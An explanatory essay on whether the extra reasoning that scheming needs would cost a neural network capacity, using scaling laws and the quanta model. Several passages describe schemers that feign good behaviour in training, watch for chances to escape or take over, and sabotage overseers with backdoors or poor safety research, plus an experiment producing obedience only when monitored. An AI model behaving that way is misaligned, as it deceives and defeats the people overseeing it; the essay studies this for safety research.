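# Which abilities would a neural network give up to make room for extra reasoning?

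## Why would extra reasoning cost a network any of its abilities?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets their values with an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent, which runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output, and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The number of parameters usually stays the same throughout training, so all the knowledge and reasoning the network learns must fit into them. If some parameters are used for computation that doesn't reduce the error, presumably fewer are left for the network's other abilities.

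The question comes from a debate in AI safety. Some researchers worry about scheming, in which an advanced AI system behaves well in training in order to keep its own goals and gain power later. One reason for hoping that training would not produce such a system is that scheming takes extra reasoning, which uses resources that could have improved the system's performance. The strength of this reason depends on what the system could otherwise have done with those resources.

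### Loss, capacity and the scaling law

Large language models first learn to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network reads a sequence of them and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) writes this as a function f that maps the past tokens x to a probability distribution over the next token y. The penalty on a single token, measured in nats, is −ln f(x)_y, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 nats if the network gave that token a probability of 50%, 2.3 nats at 10%, and 4.6 nats at 1%. Loss is the average penalty over all tokens.

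A network's capacity is how much it can store and compute, and the usual rough measure of it is the parameter count, N. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers (the design behind nearly all language models) with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss fell in proportion to N to the power −0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. Loss can't fall all the way to zero, because text is not fully predictable. For example, no amount of capacity would let a network pick the right name every time after the words "my sister's name is". Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must therefore flatten out somewhere.

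Hoffmann and colleagues built the floor into the formula. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, in other words the unpredictability of the text itself. A/N^α is the shortfall that comes from having only N parameters, however well trained. B/D^β is the shortfall from stopping after a finite amount of training. The question here concerns size, so the data term can drop out:

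L(N) = E + A/N^α

The reducible loss is whatever a larger or better-trained model could still remove, which in this shorter formula is A/N^α.

Hoffmann and colleagues reported the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) extracted 240 data points from a published chart and could not reproduce the fit. Rounding had distorted the published values, and the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482 and α = 0.35. The correction hardly matters here, because it mostly changed E and the data term. Either set of constants gives a reducible loss of roughly 0.35 nats at a billion parameters and 0.03 at a trillion.

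The exponent of 0.076 in the earlier work describes the whole loss, including the floor, while 0.35 describes only the part above the floor, so the two don't directly contradict each other. The two studies also found different relationships between loss and computing power. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes that difference to Kaplan and colleagues leaving some parameters and compute out of their count, using smaller models and fitting a different function.

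A trillion parameters is about sixty times the largest model in the data, though, so the 0.03 is an uncertain extrapolation. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that data only loosely determine the constants in the Hoffmann formula, which they call arguably the most popular one for this kind of work. For four published sets of training runs, they looked for alternative constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. Far beyond the measured range, these alternatives gave estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146. The general shape is much better supported than any particular forecast.

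The formula gives diminishing returns. With α at 0.35, doubling the parameters removes about a fifth of the reducible loss, so each added parameter reduces the loss by less than the one before. The formula also treats capacity as a single quantity, the number of parameters N, and has no term for what those parameters do.

### Why scheming might be expensive

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a system a "schemer" if it understands how it is being trained and tries to score well in order to gain power later for itself or other AIs. He estimated a chance of about 25% that a goal-directed system somewhat above human level, trained by the standard methods of the time, would be a schemer. Scheming is hard to select against because a schemer can behave in training exactly as the developers want.

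In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave an open-weight language model, Kimi K2.6, some individually harmless traits, including the goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a view of rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, in three simulated workplaces with rules that made it less helpful to some users. The reward covered task quality and obedience to the rule, and every training episode was monitored, so obeying only when watched earned the same reward as always obeying. The training widened the gap between monitored and unmonitored obedience from 1 to 18 percentage points, depending on the workplace, to 43 to 95. After the same training, a control model without the implanted traits showed no such gap in two of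 the workplaces. It showed some gap in the third, but this came from following policy and not from reasoning about oversight. The effect therefore depended mostly on the implanted traits, and the result doesn't establish that ordinary training produces schemers without them.

If a scheming policy and a non-scheming policy earn the same reward for their behaviour, the reward can't make training favour one over the other. Any pressure against the schemer must come from some other difference between them, and an obvious candidate is the computation its extra reasoning uses.

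Carlsmith divides a schemer's extra reasoning by purpose. The schemer has to decide to play along, by reasoning from a long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training now. It has to check, often and accurately enough, whether it is time to escape or take over, while humans may be setting traps that look like opportunities. It may also undermine its overseers early, for example by slipping backdoors into code or deliberately doing poor safety research, and then it must also avoid getting caught.

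He does not think these burden a schemer equally. Noticing that scheming would be worthwhile seems fairly easy to him, but checking for a safe opportunity under heavy monitoring seems harder. He compares the checking to deciding whether to start a coup in a surveillance state where the police keep trying to tempt you into one. He expects early undermining to be the greatest burden, since by definition it sacrifices some reward, but a schemer can leave it out. A schemer might also work out only once that it should play along and store that conclusion, while it may need to check for opportunities repeatedly. The stored conclusion could start to occupy parameters of its own.

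To estimate how much computation scheming would use, Carlsmith imagines a network of 1,000 layers that performs just under 10,000 computational steps in sequence for each input. If the decision to play along takes at least ten of those steps, and the network does nothing towards its reward until the decision is complete, then scheming uses about 0.1% of the computation. He credits this kind of argument to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The share would be larger in a network with fewer layers. Carlsmith mentions that GPT-4 supposedly has about 120 layers, and at the same ten steps per layer the share would be closer to 0.8%.

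A counterargument is that schemers are simpler. A very wide range of goals would motivate scheming, so training could settle on one that is easy to encode, whereas a well-behaved model may need a more complicated goal such as honesty. Carlsmith uses a rough calculation to put an upper limit on this advantage. If a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its capacity for concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 of them, each takes at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the whole. He thinks even this overstates the schemer's advantage, because any capable model will have the concept of honesty anyway, and a goal may only need to point to it. In another rough calculation, he estimates that pointing to it would take 50 parameters.

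The saving is therefore 0.0001% of the parameters, against an extra 0.1% of the computation, and Carlsmith guesses that the extra computation matters more. He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy", and lists cases it may not fit, such as networks that loop, have a memory, or can do the scheming in parallel with useful work. The last case seems the most damaging to his guess. A layer in a large transformer is very wide, and it is hard to see why the rest of it couldn't do useful work while a small part does the scheming.

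The calculation compares computation with parameters, which are different resources. Carlsmith warns that the reasoning may have to be encoded in the network's weights (roughly, its parameters), in which case scheming uses parameters as well as computation. In an ordinary transformer, the two are closely related. Kaplan and colleagues count about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so a part of the network that does 0.1% of the computation also holds about 0.1% of the parameters. In Carlsmith's example, ten steps out of 10,000 amount to one layer in a thousand. The relationship is weaker in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

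### How much waste training tolerates

Differences this small matter only if training is sensitive to them. Carlsmith uses the word "slack" for how much training tolerates performance below the best the model could manage. He compares a financial company that fires anyone whose profits slip with one that lets its staff drink martinis at lunch as long as some money comes in now and then. If training is like the first company, the fact that a model scores slightly lower than it could is a good reason to expect training to remove it. If training is like the second, it is a poor reason. Carlsmith suspects that pretraining, the long initial phase of text prediction, has less slack than the reinforcement learning that follows. He concedes that both the 0.1% and the 0.0001% could easily be lost among accidents such as when someone stops the training run.

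The extra time that scheming takes seems to matter even less for models that reason in writing. These models produce a long chain of text before they answer, and a few sentences of plotting would be a small part of it. The 2023 report mostly considered a single pass through the network, where steps are scarce. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that the extra time doesn't matter for a system like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. It gives a 75% chance that, if such a model started out with a short scheming passage at the top of its reasoning, a comparable amount of training would fail to remove it, even with a mild penalty on length. This is a forecast, not an experimental result, and the post is more hopeful about scheming overall, for other reasons.

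Even if a network can easily take more time to reason, the machinery that produces its written reasoning still takes up parameters. Those parameters are present for every token, whether or not there is anything to scheme about. The two scaling-law theories, one of separate skills and one of smooth approximation, can help estimate how much of the network's capacity this machinery uses.

### Displaced capacity

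The displaced capacity, f, is the fraction of a network's parameters taken over by reasoning that does not improve its predictions. A network with N parameters has (1 − f)N left for everything else. If f is 0.1%, a network with a trillion parameters has a billion fewer for its other abilities.

This definition excludes anything that improves predictions. A good predictor of human text already needs to follow characters who lie, plan and bide their time, and a schemer could reuse that machinery without displacing it. Only the additional parts count, such as the links from a private goal to the decision to behave, or a detector for real opportunities that has no other use. That could make f far smaller than 0.1%, though elaborate checking and sabotage could make it larger. Nobody has measured f in a real schemer, so it is sensible to treat it as given and ask what follows for different values.

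Displacing capacity first causes a loss penalty, which is a rise in average loss. The average doesn't show how that rise is spread across predictions. A rise of 0.001 nats might mean that every prediction is slightly worse, by too little for any user to notice. It might also mean that the loss on one token in a thousand is a full nat higher, so that the network gives the right answer there just over a third of its former probability. If a network lost its knowledge of a subject that comes up once in a million tokens, and the loss on each of those tokens rose by five nats, the average would rise by only 0.000005 nats, but anyone who relied on the network for that subject would find it useless.

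How large the average penalty is and which abilities it affects are therefore separate questions, and answering one does not answer the other.

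## What is lost if a network is a collection of separate skills?

As language models grow, their average loss falls smoothly, but some abilities appear quite suddenly at a particular size. To explain both facts, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a network's knowledge consists of many small, separate skills, each of which the network has either learned or not. On this account, each skill arrives abruptly, but there are so many that the average loss falls smoothly.

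They call such a skill a quantum (plural quanta), after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum might retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm or do some other basic job. Continuing the text "2534 + 7261 =", for example, requires the ability to add, and predicting a conversation between two physicists requires some knowledge of physics.

If a network is a collection of separate skills, then a network that loses room gives up some of those skills, and the remaining problem is to work out which ones.

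### The quanta model

The model rests on three hypotheses:

1. Many prediction problems break down into separate skills, and how well a network predicts depends only on which of these it has learned.
2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, which puts them in a natural order. An optimally trained network learns them in that order, so a larger network has all the skills of a smaller one plus some from further down the list.
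3. The use frequencies of the skills follow a power law.

A skill's use frequency is the fraction of tokens on which it improves the prediction. If k is a skill's rank, with the most common skill at k = 1, the third hypothesis gives

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all ranks, which makes the frequencies add up to 1. With α at 0.35, the most common skill accounts for 29% of tokens, the tenth for 1.3%, and the thousandth for about one token in 39,000. Doubling the rank divides the frequency by about 2.5. Rare skills are very numerous, though, so they still matter as a group. In this example, all the skills beyond the thousandth together account for about 7% of tokens.

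To get from frequencies to loss, Michaud and colleagues assume that each token depends on a single skill. The average loss on a token is b if the network lacks the skill and a if it has it, with the same a and b for every skill. A network that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of

L_n = Σ_{k≤n} a·p_k + Σ_{k>n} b·p_k = a + (b − a) Σ_{k>n} p_k

Every token costs at least a, and the tokens whose skill is missing cost an extra b − a. The remaining sum is the total frequency of the unlearned skills. An integral approximates it well, because the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^−α/α. This gives

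L_n ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

so the reducible loss falls as n^−α. The power is α here, and not α+1, because the loss depends on the whole tail. There are n skills between rank n and rank 2n, each with a frequency of roughly n^−(α+1), and multiplying the two gives n^−α.

If every skill needs C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for about n = N/C skills. Its reducible loss is then proportional to (N/C)^−α, and therefore to N^−α. This is the A/N^α term in the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to real language models, and a corresponds to the floor, E. On this reading, the fitted exponent of 0.35 would mean that a skill's frequency of use is proportional to its rank to the power −1.35. C affects only the constant A, so the exponent doesn't depend on how large a skill is, as long as all skills are the same size.

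*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reaches the same sum in an account that also covers skills built from other skills. In that account, the loss is the total "unmet demand" for the skills beyond the first K, and it again falls as K^−α.

### Which skills go

Suppose a network has room for n skills and its displaced capacity is a fraction f of the total. It then has room for only (1 − f)n, so it must give up fn skills.

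Dropping any skill frees the same C parameters, and dropping skill k raises the average loss by (b − a)p_k. Dropping the least frequently used skill therefore raises the loss the least. If the network kept some skill j while lacking a more common skill i, exchanging them would take no extra room and would reduce the loss by (b − a)(p_i − p_j). Such exchanges can keep reducing the loss until the network has only the first (1 − f)n skills.

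So at best, the network has exactly the skills of an ordinary network with (1 − f)N parameters. It loses the skills ranked from (1 − f)n to n. The loss rises by b − a on tokens that depend on one of those skills and doesn't change on other tokens.

Suppose α is 0.35, the network has room for a million skills, and f is 0.1%. The network then loses its thousand rarest skills, each of which comes up on about two tokens in a billion.

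For the same f, a small network would lose some fairly ordinary abilities, while a very large one would lose only very specialised ones. The marginal skill, the least valuable one that the network still holds, has rank N/C, so its use frequency is proportional to N^−(α+1). With α at 0.35, making a network ten times larger makes its marginal skill about 22 times rarer.

The exchange argument also works for skills that differ in size and usefulness if the ranking uses value per parameter instead of use frequency. A skill's value per parameter is its use frequency times the loss it saves per use, divided by the number of parameters it needs. In the basic quanta model, every skill needs C parameters and saves b − a per use, so the two rankings are the same.

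A cut-off of this kind can also arise without a fixed amount of room for each item. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a paper on how well language models recall facts, assumes that a fact gives a stronger signal the more often it appears in text, and that a network recalls the fact only if its signal exceeds a threshold, which falls as the network grows. If frequencies follow a power law, the network recalls all facts up to a certain frequency rank and none beyond it, and that rank grows as a power of the number of parameters. Shrinking such a network would again remove the rarest facts first, but the number of facts lost would no longer be proportional to the number of parameters removed.

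### Hutter's table

Michaud and colleagues describe an earlier model, from Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), as arguably the closest to theirs. Hutter tried to explain why error falls as a power of the amount of training data, and why the power is so small. The error of a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters typically falls as 1/D or 1/√D, where D is the number of examples, but experiments with large networks give exponents below one half. Hutter conjectured that an explanation needs data of unbounded complexity, and looked for the simplest model with that property.

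The result is a learner that only fills in a table. Each example pairs a feature, such as a word, with a label, such as the word's class, and the learner stores every pair. When a feature comes up again, the learner looks up its label, which is always right because a feature's label never changes. It makes an error on any new feature.

If feature i comes up with probability θ_i, the expected error after D examples is

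Σ_i θ_i (1 − θ_i)^D

The factor θ_i is the chance that the next example contains feature i, and (1 − θ_i)^D is the chance that none of the first D examples contained it. (Hutter writes n for D.) If a feature has a probability of one in a thousand, the chance that it hasn't yet appeared is 37% after a thousand examples and less than 1% after five thousand. So the table almost certainly includes every feature much more common than one in D and lacks most features much rarer than that. The error comes mainly from features whose probability is close to 1/D.

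The exponent follows from this. If θ_i is proportional to i^−(α+1), the features with a probability above 1/D are roughly the first D^(1/(α+1)) in rank. The total probability of a power-law tail is its starting rank to the power −α, just as in the quanta model, so the error falls as

D^(−α/(α+1))

With α at 0.35, the exponent is 0.26. Hutter shows that other distributions give quite different curves. With m equally common features, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−D/m), and if the probabilities fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D. A long tail of rare features produces the slow improvement. Such tails are easy to find in text. For example, more than half of the words in a book passage that Hutter used appeared only once.

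Hutter's model limits data but not capacity, so by itself it has no bearing on what a network would give up. The table lacks the rarest features because it has not seen them yet, and their absence is therefore not evidence that the rarest skills go first when room is short. Hutter chose a model with infinitely many parameters to separate the effect of data from the effect of model size, and states that the work does not consider scaling with model size. Losing capacity would not harm this learner, since an infinite table still has unlimited room after it loses a million rows.

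### A table with limited room

A short adaptation, which is not in Hutter's paper, makes the model relevant. Give the table only m slots, and give the learner as many examples as it likes, so that it knows how common each feature is. It now errs on exactly those features that have no slot, and its error is their total probability. By the same exchange argument as before, the best table keeps the m most frequent features, which leaves an error of

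Σ_{i>m} θ_i ∝ m^−α

If something else takes up a fraction f of the table's m slots, the table should lose its fm least frequent entries. This is the quanta result with slots in place of skills.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, prove a closely related result about Hutter's original table. They were studying what happens when models learn from AI-generated text, which tends to leave out rare items. If the training data contain only the k most frequent features, the table's error on real data is of the order of

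D^(−α/(α+1)) + k^−α

in the notation used here. Collecting more of the same data reduces only the first term. The second has the same form as the error of the m-slot table, since it makes no difference to the error whether a feature is missing from the data or from the memory.

A real learner would also have to find out which features are worth storing. A simpler table could store the first m different features it encounters and then stop. Common features tend to appear early, so most of its entries would be common, but it would include some rare features and miss some more common ones. Its error would also fall as m^−α. With α at 0.35, its error would be about 1.4 times that of the best table at every large m. A loss curve with the right exponent is therefore poor evidence that a network has kept the right skills.

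Networks don't have slots, either. Dohmatob and colleagues also discuss a model by Cabannes and colleagues that stores all its associations on top of one another in a single d × d matrix. With unlimited data, its error falls as a power of d that depends on how training fills the matrix. If each association is weighted in proportion to how often it appeared, which resembles plain stochastic gradient descent, the exponent is α/(2(α+1)), or 0.13 when α is 0.35. If every association that appeared gets the same weight, which more closely resembles the widely used algorithm Adam, the exponent is α, the best any method can reach with this kind of storage. So the m^−α result assumes a learner that uses its capacity efficiently.

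Small trained networks can come close to the ideal table. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained networks to reproduce inputs made of a thousand or more features after passing them through a layer with m dimensions. Their training setting discouraged superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The networks kept roughly the most frequent features and left out the rest, and their loss closely matched the total frequency of the features left out. In the cases nearest to zero overlap, the loss fell with about the same exponent as the m-slot table's. However, Liu and colleagues found that real language models are strongly superposed, and in that regime the loss behaves differently.

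### Too few examples or too little room

The quanta model covers data as well as size, and for data it works much like Hutter's table. Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a skill only if at least τ training examples use it, and Hutter's table is the case where τ is 1. Of D examples, about D·p_k use skill k, so the last skill the network learns is skill n, for which D·p_n = τ. This gives n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), with the same exponent Hutter found.

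Training time gives the same exponent if the number of steps needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p_k. If the most common skill takes T steps, the nth most common takes T·n^(α+1), so a run of S steps is long enough to learn the first (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) skills.

A network can therefore lack a skill for want of examples, for want of training time, or for want of room. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, put all three into one formula. They used a puzzle that Michaud and colleagues had devised, in which the input is a string of bits plus a code that selects one of several tasks. In each task the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even, and each task uses a different three. Every task is thus a separate skill, and their frequencies follow a power law. For a simplified learner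 that has the first n skills built in and only needs to adjust their strength, the loss is proportional to

Σ_{k≤n} p_k u_k² + Σ_{k>n} p_k

where u_k is the part of skill k that the learner has yet to acquire. It starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as examples and training time accumulate. The first sum covers skills that have room but may still lack examples or time. The second covers skills that have no room, and no amount of data or training reduces it.

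A real network doesn't have the skills built in, so Nam and colleagues extended the formula and compared it with small two-layer networks trained on the puzzle. Based on the fit, such a network seems to need roughly 800 examples and four hidden neurons (the units of its middle layer) to acquire a skill. With only a few dozen examples of a task, it would mostly fail even if it had four neurons to spare. It would also mostly fail with a million examples if it had no spare neurons.

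Extra reasoning may not displace any skills. In the quanta model, the number of skills a network learns is the smaller of two numbers: how many it has room for, and how many have enough examples in the training text. Suppose a skill takes 1,000 examples to learn (τ = 1,000) and the text has ten trillion tokens. The text then has enough examples of any skill that comes up at least once in ten billion tokens. If α, which sets how quickly skills become rarer, is 0.35, those are about the ten million most common skills. A network with room for only a million skills would be full, and extra reasoning would push out the rarest of them. A network with room for a hundred million would be nine-tenths empty, and extra reasoning could use the empty part without displacing any skills.

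The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues doesn't allow for this. It adds a term for size to a term for data, so the loss rises whenever N falls, however scarce the data are. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that this kind of formula is wrong for networks trained repeatedly on a small amount of text. In experiments with up to 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million distinct tokens, the results fitted better with a formula in which the effect of size depends on the amount of data. This is some evidence that the limits on size and data interact, although commercial models are trained on far more data.

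How much unused capacity a large model has depends on how its developers balance size against training. Nam and colleagues show that their simplified learner makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing power when it trains just long enough to learn the last skill it has room for. A developer who achieved this balance would leave almost no capacity unused. With longer training on fresh data, capacity becomes the only limit, so the network loses some skills if any of that capacity is diverted to other uses.

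It would be hard to tell from a network's mistakes whether it was short of training examples or short of room, because both shortages remove the rarest skills. Adding examples of a missing skill might not settle it either. A network short of examples would learn the skill, but so could a network short of room, if the new examples made the skill more common in the data than the rarest one it had kept. The network short of room would then lose that other skill.

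### What the argument assumes

The conclusion that the rarest skills go first relies on five simplifications:

- All skills need the same number of parameters. If some rare skills are very small, they may be worth keeping while larger and more common ones go.
- All skills save the same amount of loss each time they come up. Michaud and colleagues also work through a case where rarer skills save more per use, and the loss there still follows a power law apart from a logarithmic correction.
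- Skills are independent, so that no skill needs another to work and each token depends on only one. Language may well not be like this. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, used artificial languages with a layered grammar, and found that the layers, and not the frequencies of the grammar's rules, set the large-scale exponent for next-token prediction.
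- A network either has a skill or lacks it. Michaud and colleagues call this "probably our riskiest assumption". If skills can get slightly worse, a network could make room by degrading many of them a little and losing none.
- Training finds the best set of skills for the room available. The small networks that Nam and colleagues trained mostly favoured the more frequent skills, but a few used their neurons for a rarer skill and missed a more common one.

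The exchange argument works for any set of use frequencies, so the power law is not one of these assumptions. The power law determines how much of the loss lies in the tail, and therefore how much the average loss rises when the network drops the skills at the end of the list.

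## How small is the average penalty when much capacity is displaced?

The average penalty follows from the scaling law. A network with N parameters has a reducible loss of R = A/N^α. If it loses a fraction f of them to extra reasoning and uses the rest as well as an ordinary network of that size would, its reducible loss is

A/((1 − f)N)^α = R(1 − f)^−α

The loss penalty is the difference between this and R:

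R[(1 − f)^−α − 1]

For small f, this is close to αfR. With α = 0.34, displacing 1% of the parameters raises the reducible loss by only about 0.34%.

This derivation of the average penalty uses the scaling law and makes no assumptions about skills, so any theory that reproduces the power law must give the same result. The quanta model does so because the fn skills at the end of the list have a total use frequency of about αf times that of all the skills the network never learned. It also predicts that the penalty falls on users of the rarest skills.

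Here is the penalty as a percentage of R for two published exponents, the 0.076 of Kaplan and colleagues and the 0.34 of Hoffmann and colleagues:

| Displaced capacity (f) | α = 0.076 | α = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008% | 0.034% |
| 10% | 0.80% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 27% |

The shortcut αfR is accurate for the first two rows but too low for the third, where it gives 3.8% and 17%. Still, a network that loses half its parameters keeps most of its advantage over a much smaller one, because the returns from adding parameters diminish quickly.

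The penalties for the two exponents differ less in nats than as percentages, because R is the whole loss, including the floor, for the smaller exponent and only the reducible loss for the larger one. Under the corrected Hoffmann formula, a billion-parameter network has a loss of about 2.2 nats, of which about 0.35 is reducible. Displacing a tenth of its parameters would raise the loss by 0.8% of 2.2 nats, or about 0.017, with the smaller exponent, and by 3.6% of 0.35 nats, or about 0.013, with the larger.

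A developer could cancel the penalty by making the network larger. If the extra reasoning displaces a tenth of the parameters, a network 11% larger has as many useful parameters as before. If the extra reasoning needs a fixed number of parameters rather than a fixed share of the network, that share falls as the network grows. Ten million parameters, for example, are 1% of a billion-parameter network but only 0.001% of a trillion-parameter one. The penalty then shrinks as N^−(α+1), so with α at 0.34 it becomes about 22 times smaller for each tenfold increase in network size.

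### Dropping a tenth of a million skills

Take a network that has learned the million most common skills, all of the same size, and suppose that extra reasoning displaces a tenth of its capacity. At best, it keeps the first 900,000 skills and drops the last 100,000. In the quanta model of Michaud and colleagues, the fraction of tokens that depend on the dropped skills is

(900,000^−α − 1,000,000^−α) / (α ζ(α+1))

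With α at 0.34, this is 0.00028, or about one token in 3,600.

For comparison, suppose the network lost 100,000 of its million skills at random. Its skills cover 99% of tokens, and on average it would lose a tenth of that coverage, so it would newly fail on about one token in ten. That is about 360 times as many new failures as losing the rarest tenth of its skills would cause.

| | α = 0.34 | α = 0.076 |
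|---|---|---|
| Tokens covered by the million skills | 99% | 66% |
| Tokens affected by dropping the rarest tenth | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 370 |
| Tokens affected by dropping a random tenth, on average | 1 in 10 | 1 in 15 |
| Cost of random removal relative to dropping the rarest | 360 times | 25 times |

The figures for dropping skills at random are averages over very unequal outcomes. When α is 0.34, the most common skill accounts for 28% of tokens and has a one in ten chance of being dropped.

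The average penalty is small only if the network gives up the skills it uses least. If it instead lost a tenth of its capacity without regard to how often each skill is used, its reducible loss would be about 14 times as high, assuming α is 0.34.

The second column of the table uses a flatter distribution of use frequencies. With α at 0.076, frequency falls with rank to the power −1.076 instead of −1.34, so rare skills account for more of the total value. Even after learning a million skills, the network lacks the skill for a third of all tokens. The rarest tenth of its skills is needed ten times as often as under the steeper distribution, but the penalty is a smaller percentage of R because R is much larger.

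Scale also helps less if the distribution is flat. If a network had a billion skills instead of a million, dropping the rarest tenth would affect about one token in 38,000 with α at 0.34. With α at 0.076, it would affect about one in 630, not much better than the one in 370 for the smaller network. The tail of a very large network is therefore negligible only if the distribution is fairly steep. Michaud and colleagues measured how the loss of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, fell with size, and got an exponent of 0.083, close to the flatter case. But their fit also had no floor, and a fit without one tends to give a smaller exponent.

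### The penalty in nats

Converting these percentages into nats requires fitted constants. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues fitted the Hoffmann formula to language models they had trained at Meta on web text, code and mathematics, and obtained A = 500, α = 0.34 and E = 1.75. They used models with between 134 million and 2.2 billion parameters for the fit and kept larger ones aside to test predictions.

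At the top of that range, the reducible loss due to limited size is about 0.34 nats, so displacing a tenth of the parameters would raise the loss by about 0.012 nats. For a trillion-parameter network, the same constants give a reducible loss of 0.042 nats and a penalty of 0.0015 nats. Displacing 0.1% of that network's parameters would raise the loss by 0.000014 nats. The trillion-parameter figures are rough guesses, because a network that size is nearly 500 times as large as the largest model in the fit.

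A rise of 0.0015 nats means the probability the network gives to the right token falls by 0.15% in a typical case (strictly, in the geometric mean). If the damage were spread evenly, probably nobody would notice it.

In the quanta model, the penalty is spread very unevenly across tokens. If the trillion-parameter network holds a million skills of a million parameters each, its reducible loss of 0.042 nats comes from the 0.76% of tokens whose skill it lacks, so the loss on each of those tokens must be 5.5 nats higher. Dropping the rarest tenth of the skills would add 5.5 nats to the loss on one token in 3,600, raising the average loss by 0.0015 nats. On those tokens, the network would give the right answer about 1/240 of its former probability, and on all other tokens it would predict as well as before. The number of skills is invented, so the example is only illustrative.

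### Skills missing at every size

It would be reassuring if a smooth scaling curve proved that a network had learned all the common skills. In a 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, Michaud considers a network that misses every Mth skill, however large it gets. The missing skills are those ranked M, 2M, 3M and so on, and their total use frequency is

Σ_j (jM)^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1) = M^−(α+1)

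because the sum of j^−(α+1) over all j is ζ(α+1), which cancels. No amount of growth removes this part of the loss. The network still learns the other skills in order, so the rest of its reducible loss still falls as n^−α. The result is a power law with the same exponent and a higher floor.

With M at 100 and α at 0.34, the permanent gaps affect about one token in 480. Some of the missing skills are quite common; the hundredth skill, for example, comes up about once in 1,700 tokens. At 5.5 nats per failure, the gaps would raise the floor by about 0.011 nats.

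This penalty would be very hard to notice. Nobody knows the true unpredictability of text, so researchers estimate that floor from the same curve, and the penalty would only make their estimate slightly higher. In the fits by Videau and colleagues, the estimated floor had a standard deviation of about 0.02 nats when they left out different runs.

Displaced capacity could go unnoticed in a similar way. If every network in a family gave up the same fraction f of its capacity to extra reasoning, the exponent and the floor would stay the same, and only the constant A would change, by a factor of (1 − f)^−α. If f were 10%, A would be 3.6% higher, which is much less than the 24% standard deviation of the estimates of A in the same fits. A scaling curve alone could not reveal the difference, but a comparison with otherwise identical networks that lacked the extra reasoning could.

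### When data are the limit

The formula so far assumes that size is what limits the network's performance. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay on the blog beren.io, compares a model's capacity to a telescope's aperture and its training, or the amount of distinct data, to exposure time, since increasing either one brings out finer detail. The analogy suggests that losing capacity does less harm when too little training or data already limits the network, but how much less depends on how the two limits combine.

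In the quanta model, the number of skills a network learns is the smaller of the number its data can teach and the number that fit. If the data can teach only a tenth of the skills that would fit, extra reasoning could occupy 90% of the network without raising the loss. Beyond that point, the usual formula applies to the remaining capacity. Going from 90% to 91% displaced would remove a tenth of the capacity still in use and raise the reducible loss by about 4%.

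A sudden switch like this seems unlikely in a real network, where some skills may be short of data while others compete for room. The better-fitting formula in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, called the SoftQ law (short for soft quanta), makes the switch gradual:

L(N, U) = E + (A·N^−ρ + B·U^(−ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

Here U is the number of distinct tokens in the training data, and ρ controls the sharpness of the transition between the two limits. With unlimited data, the reducible loss falls as N^−α, as before. With unlimited model size, it falls as U^(−α/(1+α)), where the exponent is the quanta model's exponent for data. As ρ grows, the formula approaches the strict minimum.

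The effect of displaced capacity depends on the share of the bracket that comes from the size term. Call this share w. Displacing a small fraction f of the parameters makes the bracket larger by a factor of about 1 + wρf, and raising that to the power α/ρ gives a loss penalty of about

α·w·f·R

This is the earlier formula multiplied by w, which is 1 with unlimited data and falls towards 0 as data become the main limit. Under a strict minimum, w can only be 0 or 1, but under a smooth law with finite data it is always between them, so displacing capacity always carries some penalty.

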